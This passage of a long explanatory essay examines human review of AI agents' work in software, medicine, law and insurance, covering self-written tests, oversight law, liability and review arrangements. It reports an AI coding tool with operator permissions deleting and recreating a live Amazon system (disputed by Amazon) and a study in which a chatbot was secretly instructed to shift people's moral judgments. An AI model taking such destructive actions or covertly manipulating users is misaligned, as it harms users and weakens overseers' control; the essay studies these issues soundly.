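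Both habits save time, and a developer who reads the plan will sometimes stop a bad idea before the agent writes any code. But the agent may depart from the plan when it runs into an error. Tests are better evidence because they run the actual code, though only on the cases that someone thought to include.

Tests are weakest when the agent that wrote the code also writes them. Suppose a specification says a pump must shut off at 176°F (80°C), but the pump's sensor reports Celsius. The agent overlooks the difference and writes code that shuts the pump off when the sensor reads 176. It then tests that the pump runs at 175 and stops at 177. Both tests pass, but the real pump would keep running until it reached 176°C. A test that an engineer wrote from the specification and the sensor's manual would probably have caught the error, as would connecting the code to a real sensor and heating it.

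An approval that rests on tests is therefore only as good as the tests, and a reviewer short of time may do better to read those than the code. (The same is true of a proof checker, which leaves people to read the statement it has proved.)

### Outages at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a *Financial Times* report that engineers caused the 13-hour outage by letting an AI coding tool make changes by itself. The tools reportedly had an operator's permissions, and nobody else had to review what they did.

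Amazon disputes this account. It blames the outage on user error in configuring access controls, and argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions. But it did add mandatory peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

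Accounts conflict on whether Amazon introduced a second sign-off rule for AI-assisted work. In March 2026, its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers using AI. It says only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

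Internal documents suggest that Amazon wanted slower changes to its most important systems. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. An early version of one document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the temporary measures affected about 335 systems.

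A second signature would have helped in December if the colleague had seen that the tool was about to delete a live system. Denying the tool permission to delete it would have worked even if nobody was paying attention. In the wiki case, a senior engineer would have caught the mistake only if they knew the page was out of date, and showing the page's date beside the tool's advice might have helped more. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have, which is a reason to limit the damage any one change can do, as well as to review changes.

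### Approving patches in a hurry

Engineers sometimes approve changes quickly because waiting is also dangerous. AI models now find security flaws so fast that companies struggle to install the patches that fix them. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to outages at US banks and in a communications system at the National Security Agency in November 2026. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed.

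Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Suppose a patch changes how a bank's servers confirm each other's identity. An engineer can read the patch, find it correct and still not know that an old payments program depends on the previous method. A list of the programs that connect to those servers would help the engineer more than another careful reading of the patch.

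Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime. Steinhauer compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse. So a failed patch doesn't prove that approving it was a mistake. Whether it was a mistake depends on how likely an attack was, how much damage it would have done, and whether the bank could have tried the patch on a few servers first.

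### Could tests replace reading?

A software company could answer this by randomly assigning AI-written changes to automatic tests alone or to the same tests plus a careful reading by a colleague. For a year, it would trace each incident back to the change that caused it. It would need a full year because of bugs like Microsoft's, and the tracing would supply the link that paddo found missing.

Suppose 2% of changes cause an incident when someone reads them. If skipping the reading truly makes no difference, the company would need about 12,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that skipping it raises the incident rate by no more than half a percentage point. With 800 developers each submitting 30 changes a month, that would take a month, or longer if changes by the same team tend to fail together. The company should also measure how severe the incidents were, since one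 lost database matters more than ten misaligned buttons.

Developers who have read the code may be able to repair it faster when it fails. A count of incidents would not measure this, so the company should also compare repair times. That comparison would be fairer if, for several months, some teams read every change and others read none, because a developer who reads half the changes still learns a good deal about the system.

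If tests did well in the experiment, that would justify less reading only for the kinds of change the experiment covered. Companies can release many software changes to 1% of users and withdraw them if something breaks, but engineers can't try a bridge on 1% of its traffic and then undo the construction. For structures, researchers could give licensed engineers design packages with planted errors, such as a learned model used outside its range. Some engineers would see only the finished design and its test results, while others would also direct the agent from the start. If those who directed the agent caught many more of the errors, that would be good evidence that responsible charge makes designs safer as well as determining who answers for them.

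## Can an AI's proposal be free of value judgments?

A good simulation can predict how hot a power line will get, but not how much blackout risk is worth accepting. A common answer is to let the AI supply the facts and the professional supply the values. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, defends a careful version of this division, in which AI may help people discover options for an ethical decision but only people may justify choosing one. Experts first state a principle, and a language model drafts rules for applying it. A separate committee then debates the rules without AI and records its reasons.

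The division works only if the AI's contribution leaves the weighing to people. Often some of the weighing happens before the professional sees anything.

### Four places where values come in first

Suppose an agent helps a doctor advise an 82-year-old man whose kidneys are failing. Its report could be accurate in every sentence and still settle much of the decision.

An agent advising on treatment for a patient with kidney failure has to choose which options to list. If it lists dialysis in hospital and at home, but not treating his symptoms without dialysis, he probably won't consider the third option unless the doctor thinks of it. The agent can leave out an operation he couldn't survive mostly as a matter of fact, but if it leaves out an option because it would shorten his life, it is making a judgment about what matters to him.

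The AI also has to put the options in some order. Putting hospital dialysis first because it offers the longest average survival treats survival as the main goal. Alphabetical order would avoid that, but could list an option that is better in every respect last.

The agent also has to choose which consequences to report. It might give average survival in months but not the hours the patient would spend travelling to the clinic. Risk scores used in courts have a similar problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that studies of these scores often count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, although many crimes go unreported and police resources affect how many get recorded. A judge who wants to know whether someone will commit another crime therefore gets a prediction of their contact with the police and courts.

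Finally, somebody has to decide when the software gives a warning. It might alert the doctor when the man's risk of kidney failure within a year reaches 20%, but not at 19%.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that the set of options is "not a neutral menu awaiting choice". When an institution turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, it has already influenced which futures look realistic. Ji worries most about disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted guides and are least able to recover from a bad choice. The argument is philosophical, so it provides no evidence of how often a different list would have changed someone's decision. A longer list wouldn't remove the problem, because a doctor with ten minutes can't discuss forty options.

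### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even accepting a scientific claim involves a value judgment. A hypothesis is never certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence for it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

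Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk, a term that *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces to Carl Hempel. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to a research challenge that tested how well models could predict people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude that these outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss chances to help people. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money on algorithms that don't work.

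Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. On this view, an AI should tell the doctor that a patient has a 10% chance of a blood clot, and let the doctor and patient decide whether that justifies a scan.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the claim that the probability is 10%. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that judgments about error also enter earlier, when scientists describe their evidence. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as a tumour will rarely miss a danger but will raise more false alarms. If a model were trained on those labels,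 its probabilities would reflect that choice even though they would look like plain facts.

Jeffrey's reply still has some force. A reported probability leaves the doctor much more to decide than an alert does, and a hospital can test it by checking whether about 10% of the patients rated at 10% have clots. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few studies of courts' risk scores report this kind of check. But the reply works best when people agree on what they are predicting and have time to consider the number.

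### How a threshold contains a value judgment

Let *p* be the probability that a patient has a clot, *B* the benefit of a scan that finds one, and *H* the harm of a scan that proves needless. The expected benefit of scanning is *p* × *B*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Scanning is worthwhile when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Rearranging this gives the decision threshold, the probability above which the doctor should scan:

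*p*\* = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If one hospital values finding a clot 20 times as much as avoiding a needless scan, its threshold for a warning is a 1/21 chance of a clot, or about 4.8%. If another values it 5 times as much, its threshold is 1/6, or about 16.7%. A patient with a 10% chance of a clot gets a warning at the first hospital but not at the second, even if both use the same model and agree on the 10%.

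The doctor at the second hospital may never learn that there was anything to decide. This makes a missing warning harder for a reviewer to overrule than one that was given.

Showing every probability would solve this in principle, but clinicians would have far too much to read. Penda's AI Consult made more than 8,000 checks a day, so the clinics had to choose which results would interrupt an officer. Korom and colleagues explain why Penda chose a more lenient threshold for missing medical history than for missing vital signs. The alerts about history weren't unreasonable, but to act on all of them, officers would have had to change how they wrote their notes too much. Vital signs, however, were essential for choosing tests and making a diagnosis.

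Penda judged that *B*/*H* was lower for missing history than for missing vital signs. Suppose that either kind of gap has a 5% chance of hiding something important. For vital signs, if the benefit of finding it is 50 times the harm of a needless interruption, the threshold is about 2% and the officer gets a red alert. For history, if the benefit is only ten times the harm, the threshold is about 9% and the officer doesn't get one.

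These numbers are illustrative, because Penda never had to write down a ratio. It set the thresholds through the examples in the model's instructions, which seems a sensible way to avoid alert fatigue but makes the value judgment hard to see. Penda could estimate the ratio afterwards, since *B*/*H* = (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*. If one in 11 of the least certain red alerts turned out to matter, the clinics would be acting as though catching one problem were worth ten needless interruptions.

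Judges set thresholds too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that stricter judges may care more about avoiding crimes by people they release, while lenient judges care more about not jailing people who wouldn't have committed any. Developers who set a tool's cutoff for "high risk" at 35% take a side in this disagreement. They also have to choose what counts as fair, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool generally can't have the same error rates for both and also make a "high risk" label equally reliable for both.

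### Does AI advice change moral and legal judgments?

People could in principle correct for the values in a proposal, but only if their own judgment stays independent of it. In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, then considered whether to do it. The analysis covers the 1,269 participants who later correctly identified the adviser and the advice.

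When ChatGPT advised pushing the stranger and gave reasons, 70% of participants thought this was right, compared with 27% when it advised against it with reasons. When it gave the same advice without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice attributed to a human "moral advisor" had a similar effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it. If so, asking an AI to explain its moral advice won't do much to protect people from being swayed by it.

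The experiment took place in 2023 and used ChatGPT's answers from December 2022. ChatGPT's answers to this dilemma no longer favor either side. The participants also had nothing at stake, and nobody would die if they accepted bad advice.

A chatbot's influence may last longer than the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings then discussed some of the cases with them. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of cases that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

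People found the two chatbots about equally convincing, which suggests but doesn't prove that they didn't notice the persuasion. The design also makes the effect of persuasion harder to isolate, because the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but assigning the direction of persuasion at random would have been more convincing.

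People also become more willing to take ethical advice from AI once they have read some. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of people preferred a human expert to an AI. Among those who read advice from both GPT-4 and the columnist, only 53.2% preferred the columnist's, and this fell to 46.3% when they didn't know who had written which. These figures measure which advice people liked, not whether it changed their minds.

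Evidence from courts suggests weaker effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude, partly from the Wisconsin bail trial described earlier, that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of over 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where software recommended alternatives to prison for people it rated as low risk. The recommendations made these people 16% more likely to avoid prison for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. But judges rejected such recommendations more often for Black defendants, who received jail terms averaging a month longer than those of similar white defendants. Leaving the final decision to a person therefore doesn't guarantee that the person's values are better.

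Future jurors might give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) gave about 1,730 people in Japan a murder case in which a judge and an AI recommended opposite sentences, and repeated the experiment with a different case. Participants showed no preference for the judge's view in either experiment. But no group decided without advice, so participants may have given both opinions equal weight or ignored both.

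The moral experiments and the courts may differ partly because judges have decided many similar cases, while few people have thought hard about trolleys. *Robots in the moral loop* notes that most evidence on moral advice from machines comes from single encounters in a laboratory. A doctor who consults the same agent every day for years might learn to discount its values or come to share them.

### Whose values do the models express?

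In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the values in medical advice. They wrote 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which may prevent harm but restricts the patient's freedom. Twenty-five US physicians answered each case once, and 12 language models answered each case ten times.

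The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. But each model usually gave the same answer each time it was given a case, even when the case divided the physicians. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so a reader could easily mistake a firm preference for a balanced view. Even when the researchers stopped requiring a choice, about 99% of responses recommended one of the options.

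A single physician who answered the same case ten times might be just as consistent. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can ask another doctor, while a hospital that buys one model may give every patient advice based on the same priorities.

Chandak and colleagues then estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: respecting the patient's wishes, doing good, avoiding harm and treating people fairly. For eight of the 12 models, the weights fell within the normal range for the physicians. The other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4, gave the patient's wishes 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

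Those percentages are less reliable than they appear. When other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models. The relabelling had less effect on which models were furthest from the physicians. Those physicians were also volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and may not represent US doctors, let alone patients.

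The choice of model can also matter in simpler dilemmas. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, gave five models 60 yes-or-no questions about medical ethics. The share of "yes" answers ranged from 16.7% to 44.4%, but most of that range came from one small, older model, Llama-3-8B. The other four didn't differ significantly in this share. On average, any two of the five models gave the same answer 79% of the time.

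Language models' legal decisions also reflect a view of what judges are for. *Judge AI* (2026) repeats an experiment in which sympathy for a defendant swayed professional judges more than it swayed law students, and precedent swayed them less. The language models behaved like the students. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which the right answer depended on whether Kansas law, which caps damages, or Nebraska law, which doesn't, applied. GPT applied the law far more strictly than human judges, who paid little attention to it. A judge who starts from a model's draft may therefore start from a stricter reading of the law than their own, which isn't neutral even if some people would consider it an improvement.

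### Evidence for and against each option

Developers can leave more of the weighing to people by building AI that doesn't make recommendations. Tim Miller proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". The person names the options they are considering, and the system gives evidence for and against each one. For the man with failing kidneys, it might report how long patients like him live, how often they go into hospital, and how tired they feel, with and without dialysis.

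In a 2024 experiment by Thao Le, Miller and colleagues, people who received evidence in this form made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation. They also relied less on the AI, so they ignored it slightly more often when it was right. The experiment used questions with correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the method helps people follow their own values.

The main drawback is the time it takes. Five options with four pieces of evidence on each side would give the doctor 40 items to read. Sorting evidence into "for" and "against" can also require a value judgment. Three trips a week to a clinic would count against dialysis for most people, but a lonely man might look forward to the company.

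### Sets of options with a statistical guarantee

Another method, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible answers that is longer when the model is less certain. It uses past cases to calculate how long the list must be to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time.

Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic model on nine past patients with abdominal pain. The probabilities it gave to their true diagnoses were 92%, 85%, 80%, 71%, 66%, 54%, 41%, 25% and 8%. For an 80% guarantee, the method takes the number of past cases plus one, multiplies by 0.8, and uses the eighth-highest probability as the cutoff. Every diagnosis with a probability of at least 25% then goes on the list. For a 90% guarantee, it uses the ninth-highest, 8%. A new patient's lists would look like this:

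| Diagnosis | Model's probability | On the 80% list? | On the 90% list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| Ovarian cyst | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Stomach infection | 15% | No | Yes |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 5% | No | No |

If new patients resemble past ones, lists made this way will contain the true diagnosis at least 80% or 90% of the time on average. But that average counts every miss equally. Both lists leave out ectopic pregnancy, which can kill. A doctor who thought finding one was worth 20 needless tests would test for it at any probability above 4.8%. The hospital could use a lower cutoff for adding dangerous diagnoses, which would be sensible and openly a moral choice.

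In a randomised trial published by Jesse Cresswell and colleagues in 2024, people did tasks such as labelling images more accurately with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists that had the same guarantee. But longer lists leave more work for the reviewer. The method also needs past cases with known right answers, so it can help diagnose a patient but not decide whether a longer life is worth the treatment.

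### Plans that depend on the patient's priorities

For that kind of choice, an agent could write a conditional plan. The kidney patient's plan might recommend dialysis if he most wants to live longer, and treatment of his symptoms alone if he most wants to be at home. If he doesn't know, it might suggest a month's trial of dialysis followed by a review. A conditional plan suits choices where no common scale ranks the options, because the agent doesn't have to assume one.

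The largest test of something similar is reported in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Each of 250 physicians wrote treatment plans for nine difficult cases, three unaided, three with a search tool and three with an agent that sets out options, the conditions for each, and what to do if a condition fails. For a 68-year-old who needed continuous oxygen and whose cancer had probably returned, the agent ranked gentle radiotherapy first, kept stronger treatment as an option if tests showed that the lungs could tolerate it, and otherwise fell back on relieving symptoms.

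An expert panel had listed what a good plan for each case should contain. On a 100-point scale, the physicians' plans averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the agent. The biggest gain was in the treatment options and the conditions attached to them. That is useful, but it also means the agent had the most influence on the list from which doctors and patients would choose.

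The framework includes the patient's goals among its conditions, but the score measured only whether a written plan met the panel's requirements, so the study doesn't show that the plans matched patients' priorities better. No patient received treatment as a result, and Wang and colleagues leave the effects on care and workload to future studies. Plans can also become unwieldy, since just three yes-or-no questions about priorities create eight combinations of answers.

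Someone also has to answer those questions, which is difficult when the patient is unconscious. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* supports using AI to predict what the patient would want, partly because relatives often guess wrong and find the decision very stressful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that people can read any relevant evidence in the patient's emails and posts directly, and that without such evidence the prediction will rest on what other people want. The first point is weaker when there are 20 years of emails to read. But an agent could find the relevant messages and show them to the family without predicting anything, leaving the interpretation to people who knew the patient.

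### How far could the division hold?

Researchers could test how much a proposal's framing affects patients' choices. Patients would record their priorities before getting any advice, and their doctors would then receive reports that give the same facts but list different options first. If 60% of patients chose dialysis when it came first and 50% when it came last, the order would have changed at least one decision in ten. Detecting that difference would take about 390 patients in each group. Another group could receive conditional plans. If their choices matched their recorded priorities more closely, that would be good evidence that better design can let patients do more of the weighing themselves.

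Thresholds would be easier to study. A hospital could work out the ratio of benefit to harm that each of its alerts implies, then ask its doctors and patients what ratio they would choose. If most answers were close to the software's, a fixed threshold would be a reasonable way to save attention. If they ranged from 5 to 20, any single threshold would impose some people's values on others, and the hospital would need to justify its choice or let doctors adjust it.

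Finding out whether professionals' values stay independent of an agent's would take longer. Physicians could answer Chandak and colleagues' dilemmas before their hospital introduces an agent and again a year later, alongside physicians at hospitals without one. If those with the agent moved towards its answers, the hospital could no longer treat their approval as an independent check on the agent's values.

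## Rules and working arrangements for human review

Laws on AI often require that a person be able to overrule it. They rarely specify how long that person gets for each case, or how many of the AI's mistakes they should catch. Institutions decide this when they organise the work, so two hospitals can follow the same law and give patients very different protection.

### The EU's oversight duties

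The EU's AI Act places duties on the developer of a high-risk AI system and on the institution that uses it. Under Article 14, the developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

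Article 26 requires the institution to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The institution must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems to endanger people, the institution must suspend it and tell the developer.

*Regulating AI Agents* notes that the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The listed uses include helping judges research the law and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Many agents belong to neither group. The Act will cover an agent that researches a point of law for a judge, but probably not one that does the same research for a law firm.

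Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since training didn't seem to protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from flawed advice. Article 26 comes closer to what reviewers need, because a hospital that gives a doctor 20 seconds per summary would struggle to show that it supports its reviewers. But a regulator would have to examine workloads to discover how little time the doctor has, since the hospital's records would show only that a trained doctor approved every summary.

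*Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable and that each party's role is clear. With an agent, one company may supply the model, another may build the agent, and a hospital may connect it to patient records. If the model's supplier updates it, the hospital might not learn that the agent now handles allergies differently.

### Review as a reason not to regulate

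In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's advice can determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that makes recommendations to clinicians if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

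FDA guidance recommends that developers explain what the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. It treats urgent decisions as a problem because a clinician may not have time to review them independently.

The test concerns what clinicians could do, which may differ from what they do. CORA, the dermatology agent, was roughly as open as the test requires, but its citations often led physicians to accept a wrong answer.

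The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. BMJ Future Health (2026) criticizes this recommendation for assuming that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can take on the extra work.

Even software cleared by the FDA may have little evidence of benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a registered prospective trial, and three had a study of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Some of the others do narrow jobs, such as measuring an organ on a scan, for which a good accuracy study may be enough. But a hospital can't treat clearance as proof that patients will do better.

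### A human decision in health insurance

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the patient's own circumstances.

The law restricts refusals but leaves insurers fairly free to automate approvals. That seems sensible, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, but a patient who is wrongly refused can go without treatment.

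A signature is poor evidence of careful checking, though, just as it is under courts' rules on verifying citations. An insurer could give one doctor 300 AI-prepared refusals to review in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 96 seconds for each. A regulator would learn more from how long doctors spend on each refusal, how many they decline to sign, and how many patients win on appeal.

Doctors' organisations want this kind of rule applied more widely. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes American Medical Association (AMA) policies that call for physician review of coverage decisions and more openness about AI's part in them. The AMA lobbies for these policies, but insurers have no legal duty to follow them.

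### The AMA's framework for agents

In October 2026, the AMA published a framework for agents that perform clinical functions. According to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026), its main principle is that an agent needs supporting evidence before it takes on a clinical function and must keep performing well afterwards. The framework also includes four questions about which tasks the agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) describes these questions as guides to liability and licensure.

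This is close to Utah's approach, in which an agent gains authority over one group of medicines at a time. An agent's skill at writing notes would not count as evidence that it can adjust doses. The difficult part is deciding what counts as enough evidence. An association of physicians has an interest in setting that standard high, and vendors have an interest in setting it low.

The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out a policy that AI can't hold a physician's licence. But the policy doesn't settle whose licence should cover an agent's work when no doctor sees it first, as in the later phases of Utah's pilots.

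### Who is liable?

A US patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. Whether the doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the doctor was negligent.

Suppose an agent recommends five times the usual dose of a blood thinner. A doctor who prescribes it without checking would probably be liable if the patient bled, because a competent doctor would have noticed the error. If the agent recommended the standard dose and the patient bled because of a condition nobody could have known about, the doctor would probably not be liable.

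Suppose the agent correctly warns of a possible blood clot. A doctor who dismisses the warning without examining the patient is at serious legal risk, since the log is proof that the doctor was warned. A doctor who dismisses it after examining the patient and recording good grounds to think a clot unlikely might well win a lawsuit.

These rules reward doctors for staying close to ordinary practice. A doctor who rejects an agent's unusual recommendation and gives the standard treatment is fairly safe from liability, even if the unusual treatment would have worked better. That could change if using AI becomes part of what competent doctors do.

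A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own, for example if it ignored reports that a tool was failing. Developers can face claims over a defective product, but may argue that a professional made the final decision. An EU directive due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so an injured person won't have to prove that its maker was careless, but will generally still have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm.

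The AMA wants responsibility for failures of clinical AI to be shared. Its issue brief, published on 29 October 2026, sets out how different parties should answer for these failures (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Doctors can't be the only protection against harm, in the AMA's view, when they don't control how others build and install the tools. This is the objection behind the moral crumple zone, raised here on behalf of the physicians who would take the blame.

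Courts also decide liability too late to organise the work. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations in which nobody has clear responsibility for buying, testing, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system, even though plenty of law applies. When a court decides who pays for a missed sepsis case, it can't go back and appoint someone to check each month whether the sepsis alert still works.

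### Six ways to arrange the review

| Arrangement | What people do | What it can catch | How it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Permit each action in advance | Actions that look wrong on their face | People stop reading | Usage data and small tests |
| Alerts by severity | Answer serious warnings and glance at the rest | Dangers the software recognises | A missing alert leaves nothing to review | Randomised trial: better notes, no clear benefit to patients |
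| Judging first | Record an answer before seeing the AI's | Errors the person would not have made alone | Saves little time, and people may still switch | Experiments on written cases, with mixed results |
| Sampled audit | Recheck a random share afterwards | Errors that recur | Too late for the patient concerned | In use or planned, with little outcome evidence |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | Handle what the AI passes on | Errors the AI is unsure about | Confident mistakes go straight through | Early results from pilots |
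| Later review by a supervising doctor | Read the AI's notes and plan before the patient gets advice | Bad plans based on good notes | The doctor can't see what the AI failed to ask | Simulated consultations |

Having a person approve each action separately makes most sense for the few that nobody can undo. For the rest, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together.

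People review every message that some health chatbots send. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Mo, a chatbot from the company Alan Health. A physician must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Staff monitored all the responses from another chatbot, Therabot, and contacted patients after an inappropriate response or an immediate safety concern. Both methods can correct bad advice soon after it appears. That is soon enough for a minor problem such as a rash, but a 15-minute delay could be dangerous if the chatbot has told someone having a heart attack to rest.

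Clinician review can fail to stop much of an AI tool's bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes a study in 16 Kenyan clinics in which an AI tool gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often about medicines. Clinicians adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, or about 46 of every thousand visits. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, so the errors may mostly have been minor or easy to recover from.

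Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's proposal should protect their independence, and it leaves a record of what they thought. The diagnosis trials described earlier give mixed evidence on whether it improves decisions. People who judge first also have to do the work without help, so a hospital would probably reserve this arrangement for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

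A sampled audit does more to measure how well a system works than to protect individuals. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 letters a week and 1% of them contain a serious error. If doctors recheck 50 at random each week and recognise every error they see, they have about a 40% chance of finding one in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. By then, around 40 patients will have received a letter with a serious error. The audit is still worth doing, because without it that number would keep growing.

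Escalation depends on the AI identifying the cases it can't handle. Auditing the cases it didn't escalate partly offsets this weakness, and Utah plans to combine the two methods in the later phases of its pilots.

### Guardrailed AMIE

Google has tested a version of AMIE, its experimental medical chatbot, in which a supervising doctor reviews the chatbot's work after it talks to the patient. Guardrails stop the chatbot from giving patients a diagnosis or individual advice. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* explains that the chatbot ends the conversation once it has taken a sufficient history, and sends its possible diagnoses and treatment plan only to the doctor. The doctor can edit the notes and the plan, and decides what to tell the patient.

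In Google's 2025 study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios and consulted by text. The study compared the chatbot with two groups, one of primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. Evaluators rated the chatbot's histories, summaries and plans above those of both groups, and the final decisions after a physician's review were better too. Supervising the chatbot took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work.

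This is encouraging, but the setting favoured the AI. Clinicians rarely work by text chat or take a history without giving any advice, so the study probably underestimates them, as Google acknowledges. Actors also know which symptoms they are supposed to have, while a real patient may not mention that they stopped taking their tablets unless asked.

The design prevents advice from reaching a patient until a doctor has agreed to it, but it handles missing information less well. Like Doctronic's reviewers, the supervising doctor reads a history the AI collected, and a well-written summary can make a gap hard to notice. Letting the doctor send a question back to the patient would help, as long as this doesn't count against the doctor's productivity.

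### Oversight before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering, real-time monitoring and later auditing. Their advice comes from fieldwork and other people's research, and they haven't tested it in a trial.

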